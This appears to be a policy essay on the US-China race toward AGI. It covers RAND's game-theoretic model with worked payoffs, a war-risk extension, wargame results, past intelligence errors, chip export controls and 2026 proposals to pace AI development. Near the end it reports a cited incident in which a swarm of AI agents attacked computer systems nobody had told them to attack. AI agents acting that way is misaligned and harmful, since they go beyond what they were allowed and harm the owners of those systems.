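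Many of the remedies for AI risks are political, such as treaties and laws, and faster AI progress does little to speed them up. Secrecy also makes public debate harder. Safety tests lose most of their value if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails one. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

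They then question whether the winner would dominate. A country might need to be far ahead to do so, and rivals can steal models or copy them cheaply.

Two years after Aschenbrenner's essay, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* grouped the dangers into three: the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. Two of its three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers are not independent. The later paper points out that Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the United States reaches superintelligence without a Chinese attack, cares about its own safety rules, and gets China to accept them without too great a sacrifice. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States.

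These arguments are weakest if China will race whatever the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do in that case, because they consider it unrealistic. They think American racing would persuade China to race. In 2025 they saw few signs of a race: governments were investing little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries, and many companies published their models for anyone to use.

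They summarise their case in a series of payoff tables. In the first, a country gets 4 points for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone, so it should race whatever its rival does. In the last, it gets 3 for racing alone, 5 if both hold back and 1 if both race, so it should hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so the tables restate the argument clearly but add no evidence for it.

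### Could faster progress bring stability?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues for moving quickly because it is dangerous not to know what a rival has. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects AGI, once it exists, to help governments predict how an opponent would react to a blockade or sanctions. If both sides used similar simulations, they might misread each other less often.

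But most of those crises happened after both superpowers had nuclear weapons, so the arrival of a new weapon did not end the uncertainty. Hotlines, satellites and arms treaties reduced it over the following decades. Kreps also expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which would be a long and dangerous wait that faster development could shorten. In the same collection, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, faster development would save little time.

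Kreps's argument depends on openness, but governments and companies could publish test results and the amount of compute they use, as she suggests, without moving any faster.

### RAND's model of the race

A simple game in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) illustrates the conflict between national and shared interests. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and racing, which is faster but riskier. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either races, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

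Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 30% and *c* is 10. A country that races alone has a 70% chance of being first, so its expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 − 10 = 66. The table shows a country's expected payoff in all four cases.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 34 |
| Race | 66 | 50 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 50, although both would get 60 if they held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*. The left-hand side is the extra chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first, here 0.2 × 80 = 16, so racing is the best choice as long as the shared cost is below 16.

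If the cost is 20, racing alone yields 56, less than the 60 from mutual restraint. Neither country wants to start a race, but each would join one, because if its rival races, racing yields 40 and holding back yields 24. Holding back is better by 4 if the rival also holds back and worse by 16 if the rival races, so a country should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too (16 ÷ (16 + 4)).

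Verification can provide that confidence. If inspections raised each country's confidence in its rival's restraint from 60% to 90%, both would stop racing. But inspections alone would not help when the loss is only 10, because a country would still gain by racing even if it knew its rival was holding back.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one builds AGI. The countries can then agree to hold back and threaten to race forever if either cheats. Suppose the cost is 10 again and the countries' payoffs before AGI arrives don't depend on their pace. A country gains by cheating only if AGI is likely to arrive before the other side responds. The agreement holds if the chance of AGI arriving in the round when a country cheats is below 10/16, or about 63%.

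Quick detection can make restraint worthwhile even when a single round of the game is a prisoner's dilemma. AGI is unlikely to arrive before inspectors notice cheating if they would notice it within a month, but if cheating could stay hidden for two years, the threat of a later race might not deter anyone. An agreement therefore becomes harder to keep as AGI gets closer, unless inspections also get faster.

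The model assumes that both countries have the same information and payoffs. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) analyzes a different game with a more pessimistic result, in which the United States and China sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike each make the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds shared dangers such as misaligned AI.

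### When a risk of war changes the best choice

Abraham and colleagues treat a race as equally dangerous whether one country races or both do, so a country that joins a race adds no danger. They suggest that later work consider the added danger when both countries race, and the calculation below includes it. This extension is illustrative and does not come from RAND, and no study has measured the values it uses.

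Let *c*, the total loss from every danger except war, be 8, and let the loss to each country from a war be 200, twice the value of being first. Each percentage point of war risk then adds an expected loss of 2. The gain from racing is still 16. A country that starts a race loses 8, plus 2 for each percentage point of war risk it adds. A country that joins a race loses only the amount for added war risk, because its rival has already created the other dangers.

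| Effect of racing on war | Chance of war if neither, one or both race | Cost of starting | Cost of joining | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear leader deters war | 10%, 7%, 10% | 2 | 6 | Race |
| No effect | 10%, 10%, 10% | 8 | 0 | Race |
| Moderate rise | 10%, 15%, 20% | 18 | 10 | Copy the rival |
| Large rise only when both race | 10%, 12%, 22% | 12 | 20 | Do the opposite of the rival |
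| Large rise throughout | 10%, 15%, 25% | 18 | 20 | Hold back |

The situation in the fourth row may be the most dangerous. Each country wants to be the only one racing, so each has a reason to commit early and publicly, hoping the other will back down. If both commit, both race, which is the outcome they most wanted to avoid.

All five rows start from a 10% chance of war, yet the best choice varies from racing to holding back. Raising the starting figure to 30% would not change any of these choices if racing still added or removed the same number of percentage points. The forecast matters when racing changes the risk in proportion to its starting level. For example, if starting a race raises the risk by half, a government should start one if it accepts the lowest of the earlier ten-year estimates (3%, which gives a loss of 11), but not if it accepts the highest estimate for the three leading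 powers (22%, which gives a loss of 30).

If a clear lead instead halved the risk, the higher forecast would make racing more attractive. A high forecast therefore strengthens whichever view of racing a government already holds, so people who agree that war is likely can draw opposite conclusions about whether to race.

The assumed size of the loss also matters. If war would probably become nuclear and the loss were 1,000 instead of 200, an increase of just two percentage points in the chance of war would make joining a race a mistake.

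Research on past arms races is only weak evidence of how much racing raises the risk of war. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace found that 23 of 28 disputes between countries in an arms race had led to war, compared with 3 of 71 other disputes. Critics replied that he had counted each World War many times, once for each pair of enemies. Countries that expect to fight also have more reason to arm, so expecting war may explain part of the link. The longest nuclear arms race, between the United States and the Soviet Union, ended without a war between them.

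### The Two Moonshots exercises

Officials are unlikely to calculate payoffs in a crisis, and their assumptions about AI may matter more. Predd and colleagues ran RAND's Two Moonshots exercise six times. In the scenario, participants first learn from American intelligence that China is starting a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

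Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder Chinese progress or speed up American work. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Players who believed in a first-mover advantage, a lasting benefit from being first, tended to give the more aggressive advice described earlier. This belief also affected how seriously they considered steps that could destabilise relations with China.

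The exercise didn't test whether belief in a first-mover advantage caused the aggression. People who already favoured a hard line on China may have found that belief easier to accept. The scenario also told everyone that China was racing, which real officials would have to infer from uncertain intelligence. Many participants saw this problem and wanted the government to be able to check claims about AI quickly and judge whether a lead would last.

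### Past mistakes about rivals' weapons

The Manhattan Project began as a race, driven by fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had some of the world's best physicists. But in 1942 German officials decided against a full-scale bomb programme, and their scientists never built a working reactor. American investigators learned this from captured papers in late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project around that time, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan the following August.

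In the mid-1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range bombers by 1960, but it had fewer than 200. At an air show in 1955, the Soviets had made their force look larger by flying the same aircraft past spectators more than once.

The supposed missile gap was a bigger mistake. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, and some forecasts gave it hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961, satellite photographs had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably about four. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The United States was in fact ahead, which was one reason Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, so the buildup prompted by the mistaken forecasts may have helped cause the Cuban missile crisis.

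Intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals. In 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet nuclear test, but the test took place in August 1949. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than Western agencies had believed.

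These cases show that estimates of a secret programme can be far off in either direction. They don't show whether overestimates or underestimates are more common, because they are famous for being wrong. In the trust version of RAND's game, with a shared cost of 20, a country should hold back if it thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival will race, but race if it thinks the chance is 30%. An overestimate could therefore start a race that neither country wanted, while an underestimate could leave a cautious country behind.

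Some of the people who warn of foreign threats in AI also profit from them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares technology companies with earlier groups that had privileged information and an interest in exaggerating foreign threats. It cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But a profit motive doesn't make a warning false, and China's public silence is only limited evidence that it isn't racing, since the Soviet Union kept its germ-weapons programme secret.

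Belief in a race can spread from one side to the other. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translated a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu expected AI to surpass his skills within a year, but wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" because other companies would carry on without him. He also didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone. His post went viral, but it is evidence of one researcher's motives, not of the Chinese government's plans.

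### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines that make them. Supporters see compute as the easiest input to China's AI progress to limit. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, so the controls also serve its commercial interests.

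The government has loosened the controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Smugglers can also get around them. At a House hearing in June 2025, a member of Congress promoted the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on advanced chips and make American companies report diverted ones (U.S. Congress, 2025).

In RAND's formula, export controls affect both how much racing raises China's chance of coming first and how much more China values first place than second. Controls make it harder for China to catch up by racing. If they cut the extra chance it would gain from 20 percentage points to 10, its incentive to race would fall from 16 to 8. But controls can also persuade Beijing that the United States means to dominate it. If China then valued second place at −60 instead of 20, the gap between first and second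 would double to 160 and its incentive would return to 16.

The same fear could give China a reason to attack before the United States pulled too far ahead. The most worrying precedent is the American oil embargo of 1941. Japan had enough oil for perhaps two years, and its leaders chose war partly because waiting would leave their navy without fuel. A shortage of AI chips would put less time pressure on China, because its economy can run without the newest chips, it makes less advanced ones itself, and its existing chips don't get used up like oil. Chinese leaders would face a comparable deadline only if they believed that superintelligence was close.

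China has responded to the controls so far by supporting its own chipmakers and restricting rare earth exports. It has not responded militarily in four years, which suggests that it can tolerate the present controls, but it might not tolerate much tighter ones in the last months before AGI. The controls also weaken one restraint on war over Taiwan, because they leave Chinese AI companies with less to lose if the island's factories stop.

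The case for controls is therefore stronger if AGI is some years away and weaker in a crisis. Gradual controls, with conditions for easing them, would be less likely to provoke an attack than a sudden cut-off. Location checks could also support an agreement to slow down, because inspectors need to know where the chips are. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists location checks among the measures AI safety campaigners will ask for next and puts the added burden at perhaps 1%.

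### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In response, the American think tank IFP recommended that Washington use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify an agreement, so that both governments have the option of slowing down later. This preparation would have little downside even if neither side used it.

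Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He said that AI was now speeding up its own development, and cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, an agreement among democracies to limit the pace of progress, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger.

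To keep China from catching up, Amodei's September essay asked Washington to sell it no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and to crack down on smuggling. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated that a pause was neither feasible nor desirable because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei still wanted to work with China on safety, and praised the White House for steps towards a US-China hotline for AI incidents.

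Critics doubt this plan's central claim about China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, and how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about the competition as beyond question.

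Amodei's two aims can coexist. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union while the two superpowers negotiated limits on nuclear weapons. But those limits came when their arsenals were roughly equal. Amodei wants China to accept a slower pace while the United States keeps its lead, which China may see as a request to stay behind permanently. China would have more reason to agree if it also feared losing control of AI, or if the limits slowed American companies more than its own.

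A country that slows down alone can gain no more time than its lead over its rival. American labs are probably only months ahead, so a slowdown without China couldn't provide the year or two that Amodei wants. Tighter export controls might lengthen the lead, though they bring risks, and an agreement with China would make the lead matter less. Supporters of a full pause face the same limit. Campaigners at Pause AI ask for a treaty that China would also sign. Fudan University, in Shanghai, interprets Anthropic's discussion of a pause to mean that one would require both countries' participation and effective verification.

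The risk of war is a fairly weak argument against trying for such an agreement. A great-power war would almost certainly end it, but even a 22% chance of war over ten years is only about 2.5% a year. At that rate, a two-year agreement would have a 95% chance of running its full term without a war. Cheating, a change of government or a dispute over inspections is more likely to end it first.
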